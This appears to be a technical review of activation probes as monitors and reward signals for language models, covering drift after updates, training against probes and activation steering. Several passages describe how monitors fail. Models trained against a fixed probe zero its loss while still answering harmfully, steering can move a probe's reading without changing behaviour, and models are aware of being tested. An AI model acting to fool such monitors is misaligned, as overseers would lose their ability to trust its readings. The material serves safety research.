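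Other probes did better after training on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), small neural networks kept an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.65 to 0.68 on questions about obscure subjects. Results also depend on the base model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on a Llama model kept 81% of their accuracy lead over always guessing the more common label when tested on unfamiliar datasets. On those datasets, probes on a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than that guess on average.

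Results for code fall in between. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) finds that probes score well above chance on an unfamiliar benchmark but perform best when trained on that benchmark. Campos and colleagues obtained similar results and attribute most of the transfer to the probes recognising problems the model tends to fail. An operator who wants to choose among answers will therefore probably need to collect labels for each new kind of task.

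### Where the signal sits

SWIFT uses every entry of every layer, but Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou argue that a few entries are enough. They trained a small neural network to predict, from one layer's activation, whether the model would reach the right answer. After they removed the inputs with the smallest weights, leaving less than 1% of the entries, the predictions were about as good as before. They call the remaining entries value neurons, by analogy with brain cells that track how rewarding a situation is.

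The predictions are only modestly accurate. Before the model begins its answer, their AUROC averaged 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for predictions based on the question's length. At the end of the answer, their AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

To test whether the model uses these entries, the researchers set the top 1% to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. When they zeroed the same number of random entries instead, accuracy was 74.6%. Zeroing the top 1% in layer 2 barely changed accuracy on questions that only require recalling a fact.

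Another possible explanation weakens this evidence for a reward system. A few entries of the residual stream can have very large values, and removing them could disrupt any long piece of reasoning while sparing a short factual answer. Xu and colleagues list overlap between these entries and the value neurons as a possible confound, and they call their interventions preliminary. They also found that value neurons for different datasets often occupy the same positions, but this doesn't establish that a score trained on one dataset works on another.

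A second set of entries tracks changes in the chance of success. If V_t is the chance of a right answer after paragraph t, estimated by letting the model finish from there several times, then

δ_t = γ·V_t − V_(t−1)

where γ is a discount factor, at most 1. With γ = 1, a paragraph that raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.8 has δ = 0.4, and a mistake that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.1 has δ = −0.7. A probe trained to predict δ can choose among possible next paragraphs while the answer is still being written. With four candidates at each step, this gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH problems over three models.

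Choosing a paragraph at random gave 66.1%, and taking the most common final answer gave 65.0%. Majority voting usually does better than random choice on such problems, so these baselines may have been unusually weak.

### Correctness, confidence and preference

SWIFT and HSRM learn from answer keys, so their scores estimate how likely an answer is to be right. They don't measure whether people would find an answer clear, polite or useful, except where that goes along with correctness. A similar scorer could learn from human choices instead, but those labels are much noisier. Ziegler and colleagues agreed on only about 60% of choices among four texts, where guessing would give 25%.

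Human preference isn't a substitute for correctness either. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to write summaries that people liked, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but the researchers suspect that some labellers also treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

Wrong answers are harder to detect from activations when the model treats them as right. If a model has learned a false fact, its activations may look much the same as when it states a true one. Labels can correct for this only where the errors share a recognisable pattern. Campos and colleagues' study of model-written programs gives indirect evidence. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, Qwen3-Coder judged 72% of its own programs correct, but only 40% passed the tests, so it must have accepted more than half of the failing ones. The probe's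 AUROC there was 0.69, compared with 0.84 on a set of programming puzzles where the model judged its own work more accurately. The tasks differ in other ways too, so overconfidence may not fully explain the gap.

Campos and colleagues conclude that such scores are more useful for finding the problems that need checking than for picking the best of several programs for one problem.

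## What happens when a model is trained on readings of its own activations?

Scores computed from activations can also serve as rewards, so that training makes good answers more likely. But training changes the activations too, so a probe's score can rise or fall without the answers getting better or worse.

Suppose a probe computes w·h + b, and training moves the activation for some text from h to h + Δh. The score before the sigmoid changes by

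w·(h + Δh) + b − (w·h + b) = w·Δh

The change in the score depends only on how far the activation moves along the weight vector w. With w = (1.5, 0.5) from the first section, a shift of (1, −3) leaves the score unchanged, because 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. A much smaller shift of (−1, 0) lowers it by 1.5.

Training can change a reading in three ways. Further training for an unrelated purpose, such as adapting a chatbot to a company's documents, moves the activations as a side effect and leaves the probe out of date. Reinforcement learning with the probe's score as the reward makes the model more likely to write texts that score well. A developer can also put the score into the training loss and pass gradients through the probe. For a linear probe with score w·h + b, the gradient with respect to h is w, so training pushes the activation along the direction the probe measures.

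In reinforcement learning the text changes as well as the activations. If the policy wrote answer y before training and writes y′ afterwards, the change in score has two parts:

w·(h_old(y′) − h_old(y)) + w·(h_new(y′) − h_old(y′))

The first part compares the two answers using the original model's activations. The second compares the original and trained models' activations on the same answer, so it is another w·Δh. A better answer should raise the first part, but so will one that the probe scores too highly.

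A high score therefore stops being independent evidence. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and the probe gives high scores to 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of high-scoring answers are good. After training, 90% of all answers score high. This could happen because every answer became good, or because half are still bad but now score high as often as the good ones, and there is no way to determine which from the scores alone.

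### Probes that go out of date

Drift in a model's activations can make a probe less reliable even if the probe was never used to train the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, left them unchanged, and tested them after up to twelve kinds of update to each model. Some updates only quantized the model (stored its weights with fewer bits), while others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. Quantization lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases, and fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. In about one in seven fine-tuned cases, the AUROC ended below 0.70.

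The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. These figures cover all the updates together:

| Property | Cases where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median loss of true positives at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | 7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | 10 points |
| High-stakes conversations | 21% | 12 points |
| Requests a model should refuse | 8% | 3 points |

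The high-stakes probes rarely had a large drop in AUROC, but they lost the most performance at a low false positive rate. An operator who checked only AUROC after an update could easily miss this.

Duan's 2,520 cases come from far fewer independent experiments. The main comparison has only four fine-tuning runs per model, and Duan tested each run with many combinations of property, layer and training sample.

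Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports a more encouraging result. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four Qwen and Llama models that had no instruction tuning, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. In these successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on held-out prompts from the training collection and 0.053 on prompts from other sources, and most of the changes were gains.

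Simple geometry explains part of this. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the distance between them, or 87% at 30°. On the distilled models, the probes did slightly better than this formula predicts and kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to w, where it doesn't affect the probe's output.

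The two studies' results agree on XSTest, a collection in which harmless prompts contain alarming words. Tsatsos trained on it, and Duan used it for the refusal probes, which were the most stable of the four kinds. A probe for personal information might have done much worse in Tsatsos's experiment.

The old threshold may stop working even when the AUROC stays high. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if w·Δh adds the same amount to every score, the AUROC doesn't change but the old threshold is off by that amount. Tsatsos tested the probes on harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of these requests on the original models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

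The information usually survives an update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. A cheaper repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through the old and the new model and fits a matrix A and an offset c, so that A·h_new + c comes as close as possible to h_old. The old probe then reads the converted activation:

w·(A·h_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h_new + (w·c + b)

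The right-hand side is again a single weighted sum, so the repaired probe takes no more computation than the original. Duan reports that this realignment repaired all 111 stale cases in a follow-up test. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of the loss or reached an AUROC above 0.70. The typical results are more convincing, with probes for personal information returning to an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.86, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

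Probes can fail much faster while a model is still in training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map with an offset restored the probes in all nine cases, but a rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

A probe's score can drop because the input format changed, even if the model has learned nothing new. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with one prompt and between 0.16 and 0.73 after researchers adapted the prompt by training. Padding of the same length lowered the scores similarly. Comparisons between two versions of a model should therefore use the same input format.

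### The live model or a frozen copy

A developer can prevent drift by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The policy generates an answer, the frozen copy processes the text, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The second part of the change in score is then exactly zero.

Reading activations from a frozen copy of the model gives up most of the compute and memory that probes save. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the copy takes about 24 billion operations per token and 24 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. It shares only the text with the model being trained, so it is in effect a separate classifier of the same size.

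A frozen copy also can't show what has changed inside the policy. If training has taught the policy a false fact, the copy's activations still reflect what the original model had learned. This matters little for a probe that detects harmful text, but more for one that estimates whether the policy knows an answer.

Running a second, frozen copy of the model is more practical during training than in a public service. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so another pass through a frozen copy adds roughly a quarter to the computation. Many training set-ups already run such a copy on every answer to limit how far the policy drifts, and a probe could read the activations from that pass. With LoRA, the developer can avoid storing a second set of weights, as in Hydra-RLHF, though the text still needs a second pass. In a public service, where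 the model only generates text, the second copy roughly doubles both memory and computation.

It would therefore be convenient to train with the frozen copy and read the live model afterward. One experiment tested this approach.

### Rewarding Gemma for correcting itself

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes RLFR, a method developed at Goodfire that trains the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims (hallucinations) in long factual answers. Checking such claims takes a lot of work because a person or a language model has to look each one up.

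The researchers first had Gemma answer about 21,000 questions several times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from the answers, checked them with web search, and found 23% unsupported. The researchers used these labels to train two probes, one to find the claims in a text and one to estimate whether a claim is false.

When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to write a short passage that keeps, withdraws or corrects it. Two more probes, trained on passages that Gemini had graded, score the withdrawals and corrections, and these scores supply the reward. During training, all four probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma.

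The reward depends on both the probes and the frozen Gemma's written judgment of whether each passage is readable and specific. A passage that fails this judgment gets zero reward or a small penalty. Another penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference copy.

After 360 training steps, the complete system had reduced false claims by 58%. The published counts, averaged over three random seeds (starting points for the random number generator), show where the reduction came from:

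| Setting | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, without corrections in the text | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, with corrections in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after subtracting claims it fixed or withdrew | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the improvement comes from placing the corrections in the answer as Gemma writes it. Once the text contains a correction, Gemma makes fewer false claims later in the same answer. Using the trained model without the probes would give only the first 10 points.

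Training also accounts for only part of the reduction in false claims. The original Gemma already made about 31% fewer with the same probes and with its own corrections placed in the text. Reinforcement learning increased the reduction to about 57%, and picking the best of 32 corrections added another one or two points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded passages reached only 39%.

As an unwanted side effect, the trained policy changed or withdrew nearly all the true claims that the probes flagged by mistake, whereas the original Gemma had kept 29% to 44% of them. Keeping a flagged claim earned no reward, even if the claim was true. This spoils about 0.9 true claims per answer, a loss already included in the 58%. In about 3% of answers, a wrong correction also disrupted the rest of the text.

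### What the rewards cost

Prasad and colleagues put the cost of computing rewards for the first 300 steps at $3,818, which is 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs at $2.40 an hour each. Paying Gemini to search the web for every reward would have cost

32,768 rewards per step × 300 steps × $0.035 = $344,064

This is about 90 times as much, and it covers only the search fees. But the comparison leaves out the labels needed to train the reward probes. To produce them, Gemini graded about 660,000 corrections and withdrawals, also with web search. At the same price per search, that comes to about $23,000, so the overall saving is closer to a factor of 13. A developer who trains several models with the same frozen copy and probes would pay for the labels only once.

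Labels cost far less if a language model can assign them without looking anything up. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses probes on a frozen model as a reward. The probes estimate whether an answer meets each criterion in a marking scheme. Their 3,766 labels covered 500 answers and cost about $2.43.

### How much 360 steps can show

After training, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, once from the frozen copy's activations and once from the trained policy's own. The policy resolved 55.5% of the correctly flagged claims when the probes read the frozen copy's activations and 55.3% when they read its own. They conclude that a service could drop the frozen copy.

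However, this test could hardly have revealed a problem. The policy resolved about 52% of the claims without any selection, so even a badly damaged reading could have lowered the result by only about three points. The probe that detects false claims provides better evidence. It caught 62% of the false claims made by the original Gemma and 61% of those made by the trained policy when reading live activations.

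Both results fit with other signs that the model had changed little. Its next-token predictions stayed close to the original model's, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks. Tsatsos found that activations had also barely changed in several other models trained by reinforcement learning. The cosine between old and new vectors was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. (A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in exactly the same direction.) Probes may therefore work better after a short run of reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

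The experiment doesn't show that rewards from live activations would have been safe. Training never rewarded the policy for moving its own activations, because the frozen copy supplied every reward. Prasad and colleagues say that more training might change the outcome. The share of claims that the policy fixed was still rising when they stopped. They also tested only one model and one kind of behaviour.

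The 58% doesn't depend on the probes' scores, since Gemini counted the false claims using web search. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so a consistent error by Gemini could affect both the reward and the final count. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to limit this risk.

### Gradients through the probe

Passing gradients through a probe optimizes the reading much more directly. In some experiments, models trained against activation monitors have learned to produce activations that give misleading readings.

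*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, compares fixed probes with probes that were repeatedly refitted. The researchers started with two models that readily answered harmful requests. In every training step, a model wrote answers, a probe scored its live activations, and gradients through the probe adjusted the model. A second term in the loss kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

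When the probe was kept fixed, its part of the loss fell to zero, but the models continued to give harmful answers. Their answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how useful an answer would be to someone with harmful intentions.

Refitting the probe after every step worked much better, and harmful answers became much less common. Each time, the researchers ran the same 1,500 labelled texts through the current model and adjusted the probe to the new activations. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B was honest in 47% of test cases before training and in 63% to 75% afterwards, depending on the type of probe.

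The models trained against harmful answers rarely refused openly, though. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers were empty or garbled. The probe's score can push a model away from harmful text but doesn't specify what a good answer would be.

After training, the researchers fitted new probes from scratch. These reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, within 0.03 of probes fitted to the original models. This is good evidence that training did not erase the information. But the new probes were tested on texts like those used to fit them, so the results are weaker evidence that a new probe would recognise an unusual answer from the trained model.

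A developer can also use readings without basing the reward on them. Goodfire proposes pausing a training run and repairing the tasks that encourage cheating, which keeps the probe out of both the reward and the loss. The readings still influence what the model learns, but much less directly, because a person decides what to change.

### Checks after an update

The simplest check is for the developer to run the same set of labelled texts through the model after every change to its weights. Any difference in a text's score is then exactly w·Δh. Duan recommends a full check after any fine-tuning and at least a spot check after quantization.

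The set needs many harmless texts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 1,000 harmless texts produce one false alarm on average, which is too few to tell whether the rate has doubled. With 20,000, a doubling would raise the count from about 20 to about 40. Where harm is very rare, ordinary traffic can supply these texts with little labelling. The developer can then use the harmless texts' scores to set a new threshold and count how many of the harmful texts still score above it.

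The developer also needs a newly labeled sample of the new model's recent answers, because old texts don't show how well the probe classifies those answers. This matters most after reinforcement learning, which is meant to change the answers.

If a probe has supplied rewards or gradients, the developer needs a second probe that wasn't used to train the model in order to check it. The second probe should be trained on different examples and preferably read other layers, so that the two are less likely to share the same errors. The developer also must not use it to choose between training runs, because training twenty versions and releasing the one that scores best on the second probe selects for that score too.

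Even when the readings agree, the model's behavior still needs testing. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) re-examined 266 published training runs. Scoring the texts on a frozen copy of the model flagged 52 runs that the live score had passed. Another 67 runs passed both checks, but 33 of these still did over ten percentage points worse on a full set of coding tests than on the one test visible during training.

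## What happens to the readings when the model is steered while it runs?

Training moves a model's activations by changing its weights. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and moves the activations directly. While the model runs, software adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

h_steered = h + αv

The steering vector is often the difference between the model's mean activations on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that don't. Researchers steer models to make them more truthful or less likely to refuse, and to test whether an internal signal affects behaviour.

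Steering has also been used on a publicly released model. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's help for people who asked about building advanced AI. *Behold Mythos!* lists steering vectors among the methods and notes that Anthropic did not tell users. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours after strong criticism, and such requests now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8. An operator running probes on a service like the original would get a mix of readings from steered and unsteered runs.

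### How far the score moves

A linear probe at the steered layer computes

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

Adding αv to the activations shifts the score by w·(αv). This is the w·Δh from the previous section, but here the operator knows the shift exactly because they chose αv. The score stays the same only if v is orthogonal to w.

If a probe has weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and bias b = −0.5, and the activation is h = (1, 0.5), then w·h + b = 0.5 and the sigmoid gives a score of 0.62. Adding the steering vector v = (0, −1) to h lowers the sum by 0.8 to −0.3, for a score of 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe no longer flags the text, even though the text is unchanged. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead, a vector of the same length, would leave the score at 0.62.

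Even a moderate shift in scores matters at a strict threshold. In the simple model used earlier for averaging two classifiers, harmful texts score four standard deviations above harmless ones, and a threshold with a 0.1% false positive rate catches 82% of them. If steering lowers every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold catches 46%. If it raises every score by one, the false positive rate rises to 1.8%. The AUROC doesn't change in either case because all the scores move by the same amount.

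The shift isn't always constant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, scale the added vector to the length of h, so it moves some tokens further than others and can also change the ranking of texts.

At layers before the one where the steering vector is added, a probe reads the same activations as it would in the unsteered model, given the same text. Steering can change these activations only by changing which tokens the model writes next.

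At a later layer, the running sum still contains the added vector, but the vector has also changed what the layers in between add to the sum. The score therefore shifts by α(w·v) plus the dot product of w with that change. The second term has no simple formula because attention and the feed-forward steps are nonlinear, and doubling α may not double it. Finding it requires running the same texts with and without steering.

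### What a changed reading can mean

Suppose the probe in the example detects deception. The drop from 0.62 to 0.43 could mean that the later layers now compute from a more honest state. It could also mean that steering moved the activation along a direction that was only correlated with deception in the training data, which would lower the reading without making the model less deceptive.

The problem is worst when someone steers along the probe's own direction and then reads the same probe. With v = w, the shift is α(w·w), which is positive for any positive α, even if the probe was trained on random labels. Using a difference of means from the probe's training data for v hardly helps, because any probe that gives the positive examples a higher average logit than the negative ones has w·v > 0, so its score must still rise. To find out whether steering worked, researchers need a measure that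 doesn't depend on the probe, such as the steered model's behavior.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested both probes and steering on a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers several times per token. From the first 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe scored an answer that turned out to be correct above a wrong answer to the same question 74% of the time. However, steering along directions taken from correctness probes did not improve the model's answers, and Kirin compares the signals to a fuel gauge, whose needle can be moved without adding fuel.

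### Detecting and steering the same behaviour

The best direction for a probe may be a poor one for steering because the probe gives little weight to noisy coordinates. Suppose two classes differ by (1, 1) on average, but the second coordinate has nine times the variance of the first within each class. The best linear probe divides each difference by that variance, which gives weights proportional to (1, 0.11). Steering along these weights would move an activation across the probe's boundary but barely change the second coordinate, even though the classes differ as much in that coordinate as in the first.

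Sadeghi and Becker tested this on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions that runs from a variance-adjusted probe to the plain difference of means, and used each one to both detect and steer truthfulness and sentiment. To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

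In all six combinations of model and concept, detection worked best with directions near the probe, while steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. So an operator can raise a truthfulness probe's score a lot by steering without making the model much more truthful.

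Detection and steering are still related, in that concepts a model separates clearly in its activations tend to be easier to steer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measured this separation for 38 datasets and six models by dividing the squared distance between two classes' means by the variation within the classes. This ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the models' multiple-choice answers, though the correlation doesn't establish that clear separation makes steering easier.

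Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared layers as well as directions, in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) | 19 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, the best detection layer is nine or ten layers after the steering. A monitor there would read activations that those layers had already processed, so the formula α(w·v) would not give the shift in its reading.

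Bajwa and Poesio also found that steering can change how a model judges a text without changing what it does. They steered the model while it read low-stakes conversations and asked it whether the stakes were high. At the highest strength, its answers moved by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. When the model continued such conversations itself under the same steering, a judge's rating of the stakes rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. For sycophancy at a medium strength the two measures even moved in opposite directions. The replies went from about 1 to 9.4 on the judge's scale, while the model became less inclined to call a transcript sycophantic. (The replies had also become much less coherent, and each rating averages only 24 of them.)

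Steering may also change a model in a way the experimenter didn't count. Roy and colleagues' steering corrected no wrong answers, but they did not count how often the model admitted ignorance. Sadeghi and Becker counted this when they steered models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure facts. Among wrong answers that a model did not repeat consistently when asked again, 18% to 44% more became "I don't know", depending on the model. Among those it did repeat consistently, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Where a model had given the right answer in at least one of several attempts, steering corrected 3% to 11% of its errors, about as many as a random vector did.

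### Does steering recreate natural states?

A probe learns from activations that ordinary texts produce, so its readings are most trustworthy on similar activations. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that steered activations almost surely do not match those from any prompt. The number of possible prompts is finite, and each gives one vector at a given layer and position, so the probability that adding a steering vector to one of these vectors produces exactly another is zero.

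The theorem alone tells us little about probes, because it covers a shift of any size, including one too small to change a score or a single word of output. It also matters how far steered activations are from natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues measured on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They tried to recover a prompt from steered activations with SipIt, the algorithm described in the third section, and it failed at the first token every time. When they instead chose the token with the closest natural activation at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back. The steered activations were thus well away from any natural ones, but the nearest natural ones usually belonged to the text the model was reading.

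Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how unnatural an effective steering change can be. They gave a model ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They tried to restore the right behaviour by changing the activation at the last token. In the table, 100% is the gain from copying in the activations from a prompt with correct answers at the chosen layer and all later ones.

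| Change at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from a correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at the size that works | 54% | 82% |

The steering vector that worked was 77 times as long as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. A push this large can disturb probes unrelated to the task. The Qwen vector has a length of 211. Two random directions have a cosine of about 1/60 in a residual stream of 3,584 numbers, the width of another Qwen model in the study. At that width, the vector would typically move an unrelated probe with weights of length 1 by about 3.5. The natural difference has a length of 2.7, so it can move such a probe by at most 2.7. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked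 well there, so other settings may need a smaller push.

In the same study, one kind of edit did change the model's state. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a model to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the position after each. They then altered the activation at one written position so that it encoded a different position, without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model computed the next step from the altered position 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. This is much stronger evidence of a changed state than a different reading or answer would be, because the model applied the puzzle's rules to the new position.

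An ordinary steering vector produced the desired next step in 64% of cases in the first version of the puzzle. At least 87% of the vector's squared length lay outside the directions that store the position. But it was 2.19 times as long as the edit and had a typical cosine of 0.25 with it, so the reading from a probe that measured the edited direction would have moved roughly 0.55 times (0.25 × 2.19) as far as under the real edit. Someone who saw only that reading might wrongly conclude that the model had half changed its position.

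Steering can stay closer to natural activations if it follows their shape. If activations for a series of related concepts lie along a curve, a straight push from one to another leaves the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that, in four settings, moving along the curve gave outputs close to the model's natural ones, while straight pushes gave outputs far from them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that outputs are poor because the later layers must process activations unlike any in training. A probe at those layers would likewise receive activations unlike any it was trained on.

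### Steering by prompt

A prompt can also steer a model, and although the resulting activations are natural by definition, they can still mislead a probe. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from false answers to yes-or-no questions. The first version's classifications reversed after a short "opposite day" prompt. They then added such prompts to the training data, so that the probe had to identify the factual answer even when the prompt called for the false one.

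The improved probe's readings still reversed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation, written by another model, in which the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Afterwards the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy on those questions had fallen from 78% to zero, so the probe failed along with the model it was supposed to check. Readings on general science questions stayed roughly the same. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect.

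They also found that the same activation steering could have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation, so a vector tested on short prompts may have a different effect after twenty messages.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) report a more reassuring result in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They told Llama 3.3 70B to be a historical figure such as Darwin, and it took on the identity every time. But truth probe scores changed little for statements that the person would have believed and that are now known to be false. The role had some effect, because the scores for these statements fell less than those for other false statements on the same topics.

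The two studies differ in their models, topics and how they set up the role, so it isn't clear why their results diverge. One possibility is that an instruction to play Darwin is openly a pretence, like the stories in the first study, whereas the chakra conversation presents the claims as the assistant's own. A probe depends on how the base model interprets the text, so it can repeat the model's mistakes. If an invented setting leads the model to treat a dangerous request as harmless fiction, a probe for harmful requests may misclassify it too.

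### Probes and steering in system cards

Published error rates for probes on steered models are scarce. Bajwa and Poesio built detectors and steering vectors for the same behaviours, but for their main results they tested the detectors only on unsteered text. The closest evidence from large deployed models comes from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the steered model said less often that it might be in a test, but that steering had less effect on its unstated awareness. Checking only the written output would therefore have overstated how well the steering worked.

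Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 again combines measurements of such awareness with attempts to suppress it. It also reports that steering against the model's awareness of being graded changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. These experiments use steering to test whether awareness affects behaviour. They do not measure how often a probe with a fixed threshold errs once steering is on, which is what an operator needs to know.

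### Keeping the readings usable

The easiest precaution is to read the activation before adding the steering vector. If only one layer is steered, this gives the same reading at that layer as the unsteered model would for the same text. Sadeghi and Becker used a probe this way to decide which questions to steer towards "I don't know". Compared with steering every question, this reduced the correct answers lost in Llama from 7% to 2% and kept 65% of the benefit on inconsistent errors. However, the best layer for detection may come after the steered layer. In Bajwa and Poesio's model, a high-stakes probe would have to move from layer 20 to before layer 6.

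If the probe must read a later layer, the operator can recalibrate it on steered runs. Sturgeon and colleagues use a convenient scale for comparing conditions:

calibrated score = (score − mean for false statements) / (mean for true statements − mean for false statements)

If steering adds the same amount to every score, the differences between scores stay the same. If it changes the ranking, the operator has to fit a new probe. Each steering strength needs a separate check. As after retraining, that check should include newly labelled texts written by the steered model.

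Another option is to turn steering off and run the finished text through the model again, which takes extra compute. Steering can then affect the reading only through the words it led the model to write. A role set by the prompt can still affect the reading, because the prompt is part of the text. Scoring the answer alone would remove the role, but an answer such as "Yes, that dose is fine" can't be judged without the question.

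Activation steering can influence a separate classifier only through the words the model writes, and the classifier is less likely to make the same errors as the probe. A misleading prompt can still fool it, as stories sometimes fooled Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither the classifier nor an unsteered pass can show what the steered model computed but did not write. To detect that, the operator needs the live activations and a probe tested with steering on.
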